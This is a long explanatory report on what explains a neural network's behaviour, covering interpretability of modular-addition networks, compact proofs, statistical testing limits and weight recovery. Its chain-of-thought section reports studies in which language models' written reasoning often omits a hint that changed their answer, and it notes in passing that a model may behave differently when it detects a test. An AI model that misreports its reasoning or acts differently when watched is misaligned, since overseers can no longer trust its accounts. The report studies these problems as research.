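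The same idealisation would be useless for explaining why steam condenses, because attraction between molecules causes condensation. Whether a simplification is harmless therefore depends on the question. The explanation "The network labels a scan 'dense' when most of the breast looks white" may be good enough for a patient whose images have become much brighter, but it could mislead an engineer studying scans on the border between two categories.

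Fleisher's comparison is persuasive when the simple model leaves out things that make no difference to the output, but it doesn't justify a model that is wrong about what does. For example, a shopkeeper might be satisfied with a model in which the shopping agent chooses by star rating, although it actually buys whatever is at the top of the list. That model would mislead a seller who wanted the agent to choose their kettle. To be "true enough", a model should at least be right about what would have changed the output in question. Páez comes close to this when he says that a simple model must be "causal enough", although he would tolerate more misleading correlations where the users' needs are modest.

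### Understanding the network and understanding the world

The patient might also ask why dense tissue makes cancer more likely. That question is about her body, and nobody could answer it by tracing the network's calculations. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes questions about a network from questions about what it models. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a network is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting what the network has learned to the real causes of the phenomenon it models.

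She compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises skin cancer from photographs. Doctors have much evidence connecting a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can help them understand which moles need treatment. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical problems from people's records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the fact that they ordered a test reveals little. This suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which are only a sign of disease. The third predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91 per cent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up grooming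 and the way people pose.

If Sullivan is right, scientists can learn about the world from a network they don't understand, provided they have other evidence linking it to the phenomenon they are studying. More importantly for this report, someone could trace every step by which the third network reached its guesses and still know nothing about the origins of sexual orientation. Sullivan also accepts that opacity can prevent people from understanding how the network itself works, so her argument is no reason to stop looking inside when the aim is to understand the network.

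### When a model explains itself

If an explanation has to satisfy someone, there is a danger that a false one will. Language models are a good test of this, because many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is usually easy to follow and appears to explain the answer.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought accurately describes how it reached its answer. They compared the model's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about which option to choose. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. In the other cases, a reader would have found an argument for the answer that left out the hint that had changed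 it.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 runs, a written hint made the model switch to that option. Another language model judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and also depended heavily on the kind of hint.

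| What the hint told the model | Share of switched answers where the model acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| The question's data include an answer key with this option | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

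DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this experiment, nearly twice its earlier result. Young thinks this is probably because his hints were more explicit, his judge counted more things as an acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime. The higher overall figure therefore doesn't show that models have become more honest. A different way of judging the same runs gave 82.6 per cent overall instead of 69.7, so the exact rates mean little on their own, but in both experiments many accounts omitted the hint.

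People who read only the final answer are less likely to see the hint acknowledged. By a rougher count based on keywords, models acknowledged it in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out is different from saying something false. A short text can't report everything that happens in a network, so an account that omits the hint may be incomplete but otherwise correct. To test this, they sampled 128 responses to each question from three small models and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint, counting only responses that chose the hinted option. When the hint was the professor's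 opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90 per cent for one model at k = 16 but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. It hardly rose for hints hidden in the question's data or formatting.

This is weaker support than it seems, because someone who reads a single response is no better informed by franker ones the model might have written. If n responses give the hinted option and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k responses drawn at random from the n mentions it is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. Suppose all 128 responses give the hinted option and 16 mention the hint. The chance that at least one of 16 drawn responses mentions it is about 90 per cent, but a reader who sees one response has a 12.5 per cent chance of learning about the hint.

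Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence that these accounts affect the model's answers. They replaced each chain of thought that omitted the hint with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed the model's answer in more than a fifth of cases. But an account can affect the answer without being a good explanation of it. The experiments pick out cases in which the model would have answered differently without the hint. A reader who relies on an account that omits it will wrongly expect the same answer with or without the hint. The omitted hint explains why the model chose this option rather than the one it chose before.

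The view that an explanation must be grasped passes this test only if grasping an explanation requires more than feeling satisfied by it. De Regt's and Páez's versions require more, because a person must be able to use the explanation successfully. But a reader can't tell from the chain of thought alone whether it meets this requirement, and needs to compare it with what the model does without the hint.

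### Explanations that no person can read

ARC rejects the idea that anyone has to grasp the explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) predicts that networks will generally contain mathematical structure far too complex for people to understand fully. An explanation of a network might be written in a formal language and be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. ARC would be satisfied if an algorithm could use the explanation to estimate facts about the network's outputs, such as how often they would be catastrophic.

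Erasmus and colleagues mention a similar case in mathematics, a computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map. A person can know that the proof is valid without being able to hold it in mind.

An unreadable explanation can't persuade anyone just by being a good story, so ARC avoids the danger that chains of thought illustrate. But an explanation could still simply contain the number that the algorithm is supposed to work out. To rule this out, ARC requires the explanation to help answer a range of randomly chosen questions about the network. This resembles asking a student to apply an idea to a new case instead of repeating it.

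But a person who relies on the algorithm is in much the same position as the doctor who relies on dose-AI. They may have excellent reason to believe its estimate, and the algorithm may have derived that estimate from the network's structure, but they don't know why the network behaves as it does. De Regt would say that nobody understands the network yet. Erasmus and colleagues could say that the network has been explained but that the explanation still needs interpreting. ARC can accept either description, since it wants reliable estimates more than understanding.

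Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version holds that if an intelligence contains explanatory knowledge and falls within some class of complexity, which they leave undefined, people can understand everything important to its behaviour. The weak version claims this only for most of the important behaviour. People may use notes, tools, good teaching and as much time as they need.

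The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a network's behaviour but which no person could ever understand. A concept that people lack today but might learn doesn't count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and give no argument that it is true. They say research on networks' mechanisms needs it, because that research can't succeed if most of what matters in a network is beyond human understanding.

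The strong version of this view conflicts with ARC's prediction, but the weak version may not, because people might understand most of what a network does while an algorithm handles the rest.

The strong version is hard to refute, because if researchers fail to understand some part of a network, an optimist can always reply that they need more time or a better teacher. ARC's failure so far to understand its network with 432 weights, for instance, is no evidence of an alien concept. A proof that some important calculation has no explanation short enough for a person to follow, even with tools, would be much stronger evidence. The weak version is easier to test once someone has defined "most". It would look doubtful if the best explanations people could use accounted for a shrinking share of behaviour as networks became more capable, and years of work didn't reverse the trend.

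ARC makes a more definite prediction, which it calls the matching sampling principle. For any network, there should be an explanation, not much larger than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output without generalising from samples. This estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by sampling in the same computing time. A network would count against the principle if sampling could estimate its average output well but no such explanation existed. Even then, people could dispute whether a proposed algorithm had really avoided generalising from samples, because ARC has no formal definition of what counts as doing so.

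## Would a complete table of inputs and outputs explain the network?

If testing alone can explain a network's behaviour, a table of its outputs for every input in the stated set should leave nothing more to explain. Most networks have far too many possible inputs for such a table, but a computer can make one for a very small network in a minute or two. Networks trained to do simple arithmetic are a good test of this claim, because researchers can try every input and have also studied how the networks reach their answers.

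### Adding on a circle

People add hours on a clock by starting again after twelve, so six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Each input is a pair of numbers from 0 to 112, giving 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. They used 30 per cent for training and the rest for testing. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, the networks got nearly all the remaining pairs right.

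Such a network adds two numbers modulo 113, and that description covers almost the whole table. The network does the addition using trigonometry, rather than the more obvious method of adding the numbers in the ordinary way and subtracting 113 if the total is too large.

The network turns each number into a point on a circle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the first number, a, by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point at angle wa, and represents the second number, b, in the same way. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the coordinates according to two identities from school trigonometry:

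cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This adds the two angles. The network doesn't need to subtract 113 when the sum is too large, because going past a full turn leads to the same point as subtracting would. Finally, the network gives each possible answer, c, a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

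One frequency would hardly separate neighbouring answers. With k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and the next number about 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

The researchers tested this account by changing the network, which gave them evidence they could not have got from reading the 12,769 answers. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others instead. Replacing its scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines reduced its error even further on the pairs it had not seen in training.

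### The clock and the pizza

A network can also add modulo a prime number in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, which gives 3,481 possible pairs. Their ordinary transformers typically learned the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the clock algorithm. They also trained transformers whose attention heads always gave both numbers the same weight, and these learned a different method, the pizza algorithm.

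A twelve-hour clock shows how the pizza algorithm works. The midpoint of a straight line between 8 and 6 lies between the centre and 7. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the same direction but nearer the centre, and the midpoint of 11 and 3 lies between the centre and 1. All three pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and all three midpoints are on the line that joins 1 and 7. Every other sum has its own line through the centre, so the position of the midpoint shows the sum. The algorithm gets its name because these lines divide the circle like cuts in a pizza.

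The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. On the clock, 10 and 4 add to 2, and 9 and 3 add to 0, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks largely avoid the problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, since two numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

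In both algorithms, each circle contributes a score to each possible answer:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It depends on the two inputs but not on c, so it scales a circle's scores for all the possible answers equally. Unless the factor is zero, the correct answer still has the highest score.

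Zhong and colleagues' main clock and pizza networks both get every pair right, so their tables of answers are identical. Nobody could tell from the tables which network is which, or even that there are two algorithms. Intervening on the networks reveals the difference. When the researchers kept only each network's three main circles, the clock network still got everything right, but the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4 per cent. When they kept only one circle, the pizza network always failed for certain differences between the two inputs, whereas the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Woodward's criterion requires an explanation to show what would have been different under an intervention. By that criterion, the table of answers leaves out some of what explains each network's success.

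Networks can also use methods other than clock and pizza. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers in Zhong and colleagues' main experiments arranged the numbers in circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that a single abstract algorithm covers such networks. If so, clock and pizza networks would be more alike than their names suggest, but someone who wants to know a network's steps would still need to find out whether it multiplies or averages coordinates.

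### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose entire mechanism is a table. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it, until the hour is up.

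Block thought that this machine would converse as sensibly as a person but have "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. One objection is that nobody could build the machine, since it would have to store an estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that he was criticising a definition of intelligence, so the machine only had to be possible in principle. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects his conclusion, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour and not because of what goes on inside it.

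Block's example bears on explanation whether or not his machine counts as intelligent. Suppose Aunt Bertha and the machine make the same pun at the same point in a conversation. She makes it because she notices that a word has two meanings, while the machine types it because a programmer thought of it long before and put it on the list. Block also imagines a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body and types whatever that person would have typed. If it simulated Aunt Bertha, it would make the pun because it had calculated that she would type it. All three could have the same complete table of replies, even though each made the pun for a different reason.

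The table does explain a good deal about Block's machine. Anyone who knows that the machine looks up its replies can explain one of them by pointing to the stored conversation. But nobody could learn from a table of the machine's replies that it works this way.

### Proof by trying every case

Mathematicians make a similar distinction between proving that something is true and showing why. For example, n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n from 1 to 100. One can prove this by working out all 100 cases, or by factoring n³ − n into (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 6. Both proofs are valid, but only the second shows why the claim is true, and its reasoning also applies to every whole number above 100.

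The most famous proof with many cases is that of the four-colour theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. There are infinitely many maps, so they could not check every one. Instead, they showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if there was one, would have to contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then checked that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map. Many mathematicians and philosophers think this proof establishes the theorem without explaining it.

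That verdict seems slightly too harsh, because Appel and Haken needed a general argument to reduce infinitely many maps to a manageable list. Their proof gives a reason up to that point and relies on checking cases afterwards. Proofs can therefore differ in how much they rely on checking cases, and Gross and colleagues tried to measure this in proofs about neural networks.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

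The researchers studied the 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers. They wanted to prove statements of the form "this network is right on at least 95 per cent of all possible sequences". Each proof uses a computer program to calculate a guaranteed accuracy from the network's weights. It also includes a mathematical argument that the program's figure can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and compared 102 ways of constructing a proof.

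The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. It gives the network's exact accuracy but takes an enormous number of operations. In the podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross describes this as the baseline of "no understanding in the proof". If a tester runs only half of the sequences and the network gets them all right, the tester can guarantee only 50 per cent accuracy, because the network might get all the others wrong.

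The researchers shortened the proof by using what they had learned about the networks. The networks give larger numbers more influence, then copy each number to the output in proportion to its influence. The last number in the sequence can also affect the scores directly, without going through these two steps, but this contributes very little.

The cubic proof, so named because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the range of numbers, uses this division into steps. The scores depend on a weighted average of what the network copies from each number. In the example of 17, 52, 3 and 40, if the network is right when 52 and a final 40 appear with copies of 17, and also when they appear with copies of 3, it must be right when they appear with both 17 and 3, because the mixture lies between the two simpler cases. The proof therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different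 numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 such combinations. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so the proof can assume the worst order, which weakens its result only slightly.

The sub-cubic proof also uses the fact that a number's influence depends almost entirely on its size. Any number well below the largest has very little influence. The proof can therefore treat all such numbers as one case and assume the worst about what the network copies from them, instead of checking every possible third number separately.

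| Proof | What it uses about the network | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | The separate steps, and the fact that order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | Also the fact that influence depends on size | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

These are averages over the 151 networks. The researchers have also published tighter guarantees, of 98.45 per cent for the cubic proof and 83.2 per cent for the sub-cubic one, and a lower count of 2⁴⁰ operations for brute force. On either set of figures, a tester who ran the network on individual sequences for as long as the cubic proof takes would cover about 500 sequences at most, and could guarantee an accuracy of only about 0.003 per cent.

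The last column shows how many numbers someone would still have to find by observation to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure. For brute force, the number is 2³⁰ (about a billion), which is every score in the complete table, with 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences. By this measure, a complete table explains none of its own entries. For the cubic proof, the number is about 16,000.

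Proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained also tended to be shorter, and Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that understanding makes proofs shorter. But their method partly builds in this relationship, because they shortened the proofs by using facts they already knew and then counted what those facts left unexplained. They also say that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the networks. The experiment is stronger evidence that a brute-force proof requires no understanding than it is that every short proof provides some understanding.

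### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

The sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of only 70.2 per cent for networks that are right on 99.92 per cent of sequences. This gap doesn't show that the proof's description of the networks is largely false, because a proof has to assume the worst about everything its description leaves out, and those worst cases may be unable to occur together.

Suppose the lead of the correct answer over its nearest rival is the sum of two parts. When the largest number in the sequence is 50, the parts are 10 and −8, and when it is 60, they are 0 and 2. The lead is 2 either way, so the network is right. To save time, a proof might find the lowest value of each part separately, which gives 0 and −8. It can then guarantee only that the lead is at least −8, even though those two values never occur together, because no sequence has both 50 and 60 as its largest number.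 Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of loss by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before finding the lowest values. Without that step, the sub-cubic guarantee would have been 34.9 per cent.

Small irregularities in the weights are harder to deal with. How much influence one number gets when another comes last depends on a table of 64 × 64 entries. One pattern in this table, the growth of influence with size, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. A proof that replaces the table with its main patterns loses little, and guarantees 67.5 per cent. But the table is the product of several smaller tables, and computing that product takes time. If a proof simplifies each smaller table separately, it must allow for all the small errors reinforcing one another. They don't in practice, but the researchers know of no short argument that they can't. The worst case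 is so much larger than the actual error that the guarantee becomes worthless.

Differences between networks give better evidence that accurate descriptions help. For proofs that simplify the attention table, the guarantees were generally higher for networks with a stronger main pattern. The proofs were equally long, so length can't account for the difference. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the strength of the pattern accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantees.

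### A table inside an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can use compact proofs to evaluate a causal explanation regardless of how they found it. When researchers applied compact proofs to modular addition, they found that the existing explanations still contained a table.

Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, as did Zhong and colleagues. In the pizza networks, for instance, the MLP doubles an angle, which turns the direction of the midpoint into the sum. Both groups based their descriptions on running the MLP on every possible pair, but neither explained how the MLP produces its outputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, consider such a description equivalent to no understanding of how the MLP works.

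They found that the MLP in pizza networks approximately computes an integral, or the area under a curve. One can estimate an area by dividing it into narrow rectangles and adding them up, and each neuron in the MLP supplies one rectangle. For one circle, with φ running over all angles from −π to π and s standing for half the combined angle of the two inputs, the integral is

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − wc)

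Here ReLU, the operation each neuron performs, replaces negative numbers with zero. The first cosine contains s + φ and the right-hand side contains 2s, so the integral doubles the angle. A real network has a finite number of neurons, each with its own value of φ. The weights fit this account closely, because a neuron's output angle is almost exactly twice its input angle and the angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

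Yip and colleagues used the known error of estimating an area with rectangles to calculate a useful limit on how far the MLP can depart from exact doubling, without running it on every pair. The amount of computation this takes grows with the number of weights instead of the number of inputs. The earlier explanations had been partly behavioural, as a defender of testing could point out, but that gap could be filled. Filling it showed why the MLP doubles angles, which a complete table of its inputs and outputs had not.

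Another group of researchers used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine permutations, or ways of rearranging a set of objects. Given a pair of permutations, the network must work out the result of doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the trigonometric account to such tasks. They argued that the networks represent permutations as matrices, or grids of numbers, and multiply them. Stander and colleagues studied the same task in 2024 and proposed a different algorithm.

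A complete table could not have settled the disagreement, because both algorithms were meant to produce the same answers. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) turned each explanation into a proof, but neither gave a useful guarantee with less computation than brute force. They then noticed that each network contains small sets of directions, and that permuting the objects only rearranges the directions within a set. Both earlier explanations had missed this. A new explanation based on it combined elements of the earlier two. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks and took a third as long as brute force.

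The result for the other 55 per cent is less impressive, and the saving in time is small. An explanation that fails to produce a guarantee may be incomplete rather than false. Still, the comparison shows that explanations of the same answers can differ in how much of the network they account for. The programs must give a valid guarantee even if the explanation is wrong, so merely claiming that the network is accurate won't produce a high figure.

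### What a tester can learn from the table

A defender of testing can reply that a table is more useful than these examples suggest, because people can look for patterns in it. One such pattern is that the network adds modulo 113, and this can explain individual answers in the same way as any other tested regularity.

Patterns in the table can also suggest how a network works. For example, the table for multiplication modulo 7, leaving out zero, looks irregular when its rows and columns are in the usual order. If they are instead in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, where each number is three times the one before, modulo 7, then each row is the row above it shifted by one place, as in a table for addition. This works because every number in the list is a power of 3 modulo 7, and multiplying powers of 3 adds their exponents. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

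According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks trained to multiply modulo a prime use this trick. Earlier researchers had looked for the frequencies that networks use for addition, found all of them, and concluded that the networks multiplied by a less intelligible algorithm. With the numbers in the right order, only a few frequencies stood out. A tester who had reordered the table would have known what to look for. But the table could not have shown that a particular network had learned the trick, because a network that had memorised every product would have the same table.

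The tester has a better reply about the clock and the pizza, which is to record the scores each network gives to all the possible answers. The definition of behaviour leaves open whether a network's output includes these scores, but if it does, the two networks' tables are no longer the same. The formula for the pizza algorithm contains the difference between the inputs, a − b, so the score of the correct answer should vary with that difference. Zhong and colleagues measured how unrelated the variation in the correct answer's score was to the difference, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. They regard this as the decisive test for the pizza algorithm, and anyone could carry it out without looking inside the network.

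This is a success for testing, and it shows that a table of answers is a poor record of what a network does. But Zhong and colleagues knew what the variation meant because they had worked out how each algorithm would calculate the scores. The variation supports an explanation that refers to midpoints and circles, none of which appear in the table. The evidence can also be ambiguous. Yip and colleagues report that the scores of supposed pizza networks are closer to the clock formula than to the pizza formula. They attribute this to additional circles, which compensate for the pizza algorithm's failures when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Someone who had only compared the scores with the two formulas might have named the wrong algorithm.

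### When the table may be the whole story

The tester's other good reply concerns networks that memorise. Early in training, Nanda and colleagues' networks got every training pair right and most other pairs wrong. The best explanation of why such a network gives the correct answer for 60 and 58 may be that it memorised that pair from its training data. No rule connects this answer with the other correct ones, so listing them all may explain as much as anyone can about why the network gets those pairs right. The same conclusion follows from ARC's surprise accounting when no shorter explanation does better.

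This reply is right about which answers the network has learned. It doesn't cover how the network stores some 3,800 answers in its weights or finds the right one, just as the list of conversations in Block's machine doesn't include the procedure for searching it. Someone who only wants to know why the network succeeds on these pairs may not need those details, but they still need a reason to believe that it memorised the pairs. The complete table provides one here, since the network is right on the training pairs and mostly wrong on the rest. If the researchers had trained it on all 12,769 pairs, a network that memorised them and one that used the circles would have had the same table.

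A network can also memorise answers and compute them at the same time. Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric algorithm develops gradually after the network has memorised the training pairs, while it still gets most other pairs wrong. They tracked this by removing the five frequencies, or everything except those frequencies, at different points in training. The network's accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only later, as training removed what it had memorised. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that memorising and generalising circuits are the only two kinds that matter much for performance on this task. As the network shifts from one to the other, its answer to a training pair stays the same, but the way it produces that answer changes.

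## What a limited number of tests can establish

The networks that add numbers or pick the largest one have so few possible inputs that a computer can try them all. Language models have far too many for that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of only 20 tokens. A computer that had tried a billion billion prompts a second since the universe began would have tried fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

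Each extra token multiplies the number of inputs by the size of the vocabulary. Gross told the podcast host Daniel Filan that running every sequence takes about a minute and a half for a network that picks the largest of 4 numbers. For the largest of 20, he thought it would take something like the training time of GPT-4. That estimate looks far too low. If there are still 64 possible numbers, the 16 extra positions multiply the work by 64¹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, so the same computer would need more than 10²³ years.

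Anyone who tests a language model therefore has to work from a sample of inputs. What they can conclude about the rest depends on how they chose the sample and what they already know about the network.

### When every test passes

Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random and the network gets all of them right. If the network fails on a share p of all inputs, the chance of n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, the tester can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the highest failure rate the tester can't rule out is about 3/n.

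After 3,000 random tests with no failures, for example, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the network fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs. The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 random tests are as informative about 10⁹⁴ prompts as about 16.8 million sequences. For the largest-number network, 500 correct answers prove only that its accuracy is at least 0.003 per cent, but if the 500 sequences were chosen at random, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its accuracy is above 99.4 per cent.

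Ruling out rare failures takes many more tests. To show that a model fails less than once in a million prompts, a tester needs about 3 million passes in a row. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million tests in all. Someone also has to judge the answers, and a judge who is wrong once in 1,000 will make about 3,000 mistakes in 3 million answers, while a model that fails once in a million prompts would fail only about three times. A tester who stops at 10,000 prompts has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure that rare, but a model that answers 100 million prompts a day would fail in this way about 100 times a day. Some researchers hope to estimate such rates from a network's structure instead.

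The 3/n limit applies only to inputs that come from the same source as the tests. The largest-number networks are unreliable when all four numbers are below about seven, as they are in roughly one random sequence in 7,000. A tester who draws 3,000 random sequences has a 65 per cent chance of drawing none of these. The tester's conclusion would be correct for random sequences but no help to someone whose data are all small numbers. Nobody can draw a random sample of the prompts that a language model will receive next year, and some users will deliberately search for failures. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

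Even a perfect sample only confirms how often the network is right. To learn more from a limited number of tests, the tester has to assume something about the kind of system being tested.

### Identifying a machine from its buttons

The simplest systems of this kind are finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. Each input moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and its state determines its output.

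A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a box with two buttons, 0 and 1, and a light. Someone presses the buttons in various orders for an hour and finds that 0 always turns the light off and 1 always turns it on. A machine with two states, "on" and "off", would produce these results. So would a machine that works the same way until someone presses 0 thirty times in a row, and then turns the light on, as long as the hour included no such run.

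In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that this problem is general. For any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in another experiment. He also showed that limiting the number of states removes the problem. If two machines with at most k states each behave differently, some sequence of at most 2k − 1 inputs reveals the difference. So a tester who knows that the box has at most 5 states, and who can restart it, only has to try the 512 sequences of nine presses. For a box with up to 20 states, there are about 550 billion sequences to try.

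In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin found a much faster method for a tester who can both try any sequence and ask whether a proposed diagram of the machine is right. If the diagram is wrong, the tester receives a sequence on which it and the machine disagree. The number of questions then grows only as a modest power of the number of states and the length of those sequences. Nobody can say whether a diagram of a sealed box is right, so Angluin suggested checking it with random tests instead. The tester can then be confident that the diagram is nearly always right, but may still miss a rare exception. For example, if the diagram is wrong only when the first thirty presses are all 0, a random test will reveal the error about once in a billion tries.

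Even a tester who knew all of the box's behaviour could identify only the smallest machine that would produce it. The box might have two "off" states that respond identically to every later sequence of presses, and no test could tell them apart. More importantly, the tester has to learn the limit on the number of states in some way other than testing, because it is a fact about the inside of the machine. For a language model, any such limit would be far too large to help.

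### Recovering weights by asking questions

Testing can reveal much more about some neural networks. Rolnick and Körding (2019) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that a tester can often recover a network's weights from its outputs alone.

Their method relies on ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Consider a network with one input, x, and the output 3 × ReLU(2x − 4). The output is 0 until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 each time x increases by 1. A tester can find both the bend and the slope by trying different values of x. Testing can't distinguish this network from 6 × ReLU(x − 2), which gives the same output for every x, but the two versions differ only in how they split the factor of 6 between two weights.

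In a network with more inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches on at a flat boundary, such as a line or a plane. Boundaries for neurons in later layers bend where they cross those of earlier neurons. Rolnick and Körding's program searches along random lines for points where the slope of the output changes, and works out the direction of the boundary at each point. It then checks whether the boundary is still flat far from that point. If it is, the boundary belongs to a neuron in the first layer. For the next layer, the program measures how sharply a boundary bends where it crosses an earlier one, and uses this to work out the weight between the two neurons.

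Rolnick and Körding proved that this recovers the weights and the arrangement of the layers, apart from the order of neurons within a layer and the kind of rescaling in the example. The proof requires the boundaries of connected neurons to cross and the output to follow a different formula on each side of every boundary. They tested the method on small networks, including some trained to recognise handwritten digits. It recovered the first layer very accurately in networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer in two-layer networks.

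Testing can't determine every weight. If one neuron is always off when another is on, a small change to the weight between them doesn't affect the output. The method also fails if the network's owner adds noise to the outputs, and its success can't be guaranteed in advance. *Universal Joint Approximation of Manifolds and Densities by Simple Injective Flows* (2021) points out that even someone who has the weights has no simple way to check the condition about formulas. Language models are harder still, because a tester who can only type words can't move smoothly from one word to the next to look for a bend.

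Still, when Rolnick and Körding's conditions hold, a tester who can see the exact output for any input can rebuild the network and carry out on the copy every intervention that a researcher could carry out on the original. Behaviour can therefore sometimes determine what happens inside a network, even though clock and pizza networks can give identical answers.

At this point the tester has only the model's weights, which anyone who downloads an open model has from the start. Erasmus and colleagues hold that a list of weights counts as an explanation. If it doesn't, the tester still has to explain the behaviour.

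### The distance to the nearest rival

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a general theory of when a finite experiment can establish a claim about how a network computes. The theory covers experiments on the network's inputs and outputs as well as on its internals.

To establish that two attention heads are enough to carry a model's answer, a researcher has to rule out every possible mechanism that would make the claim false. A few trials rule out mechanisms whose results would be very different from those of the real one, but the mechanism with the most similar results is the hardest to rule out.

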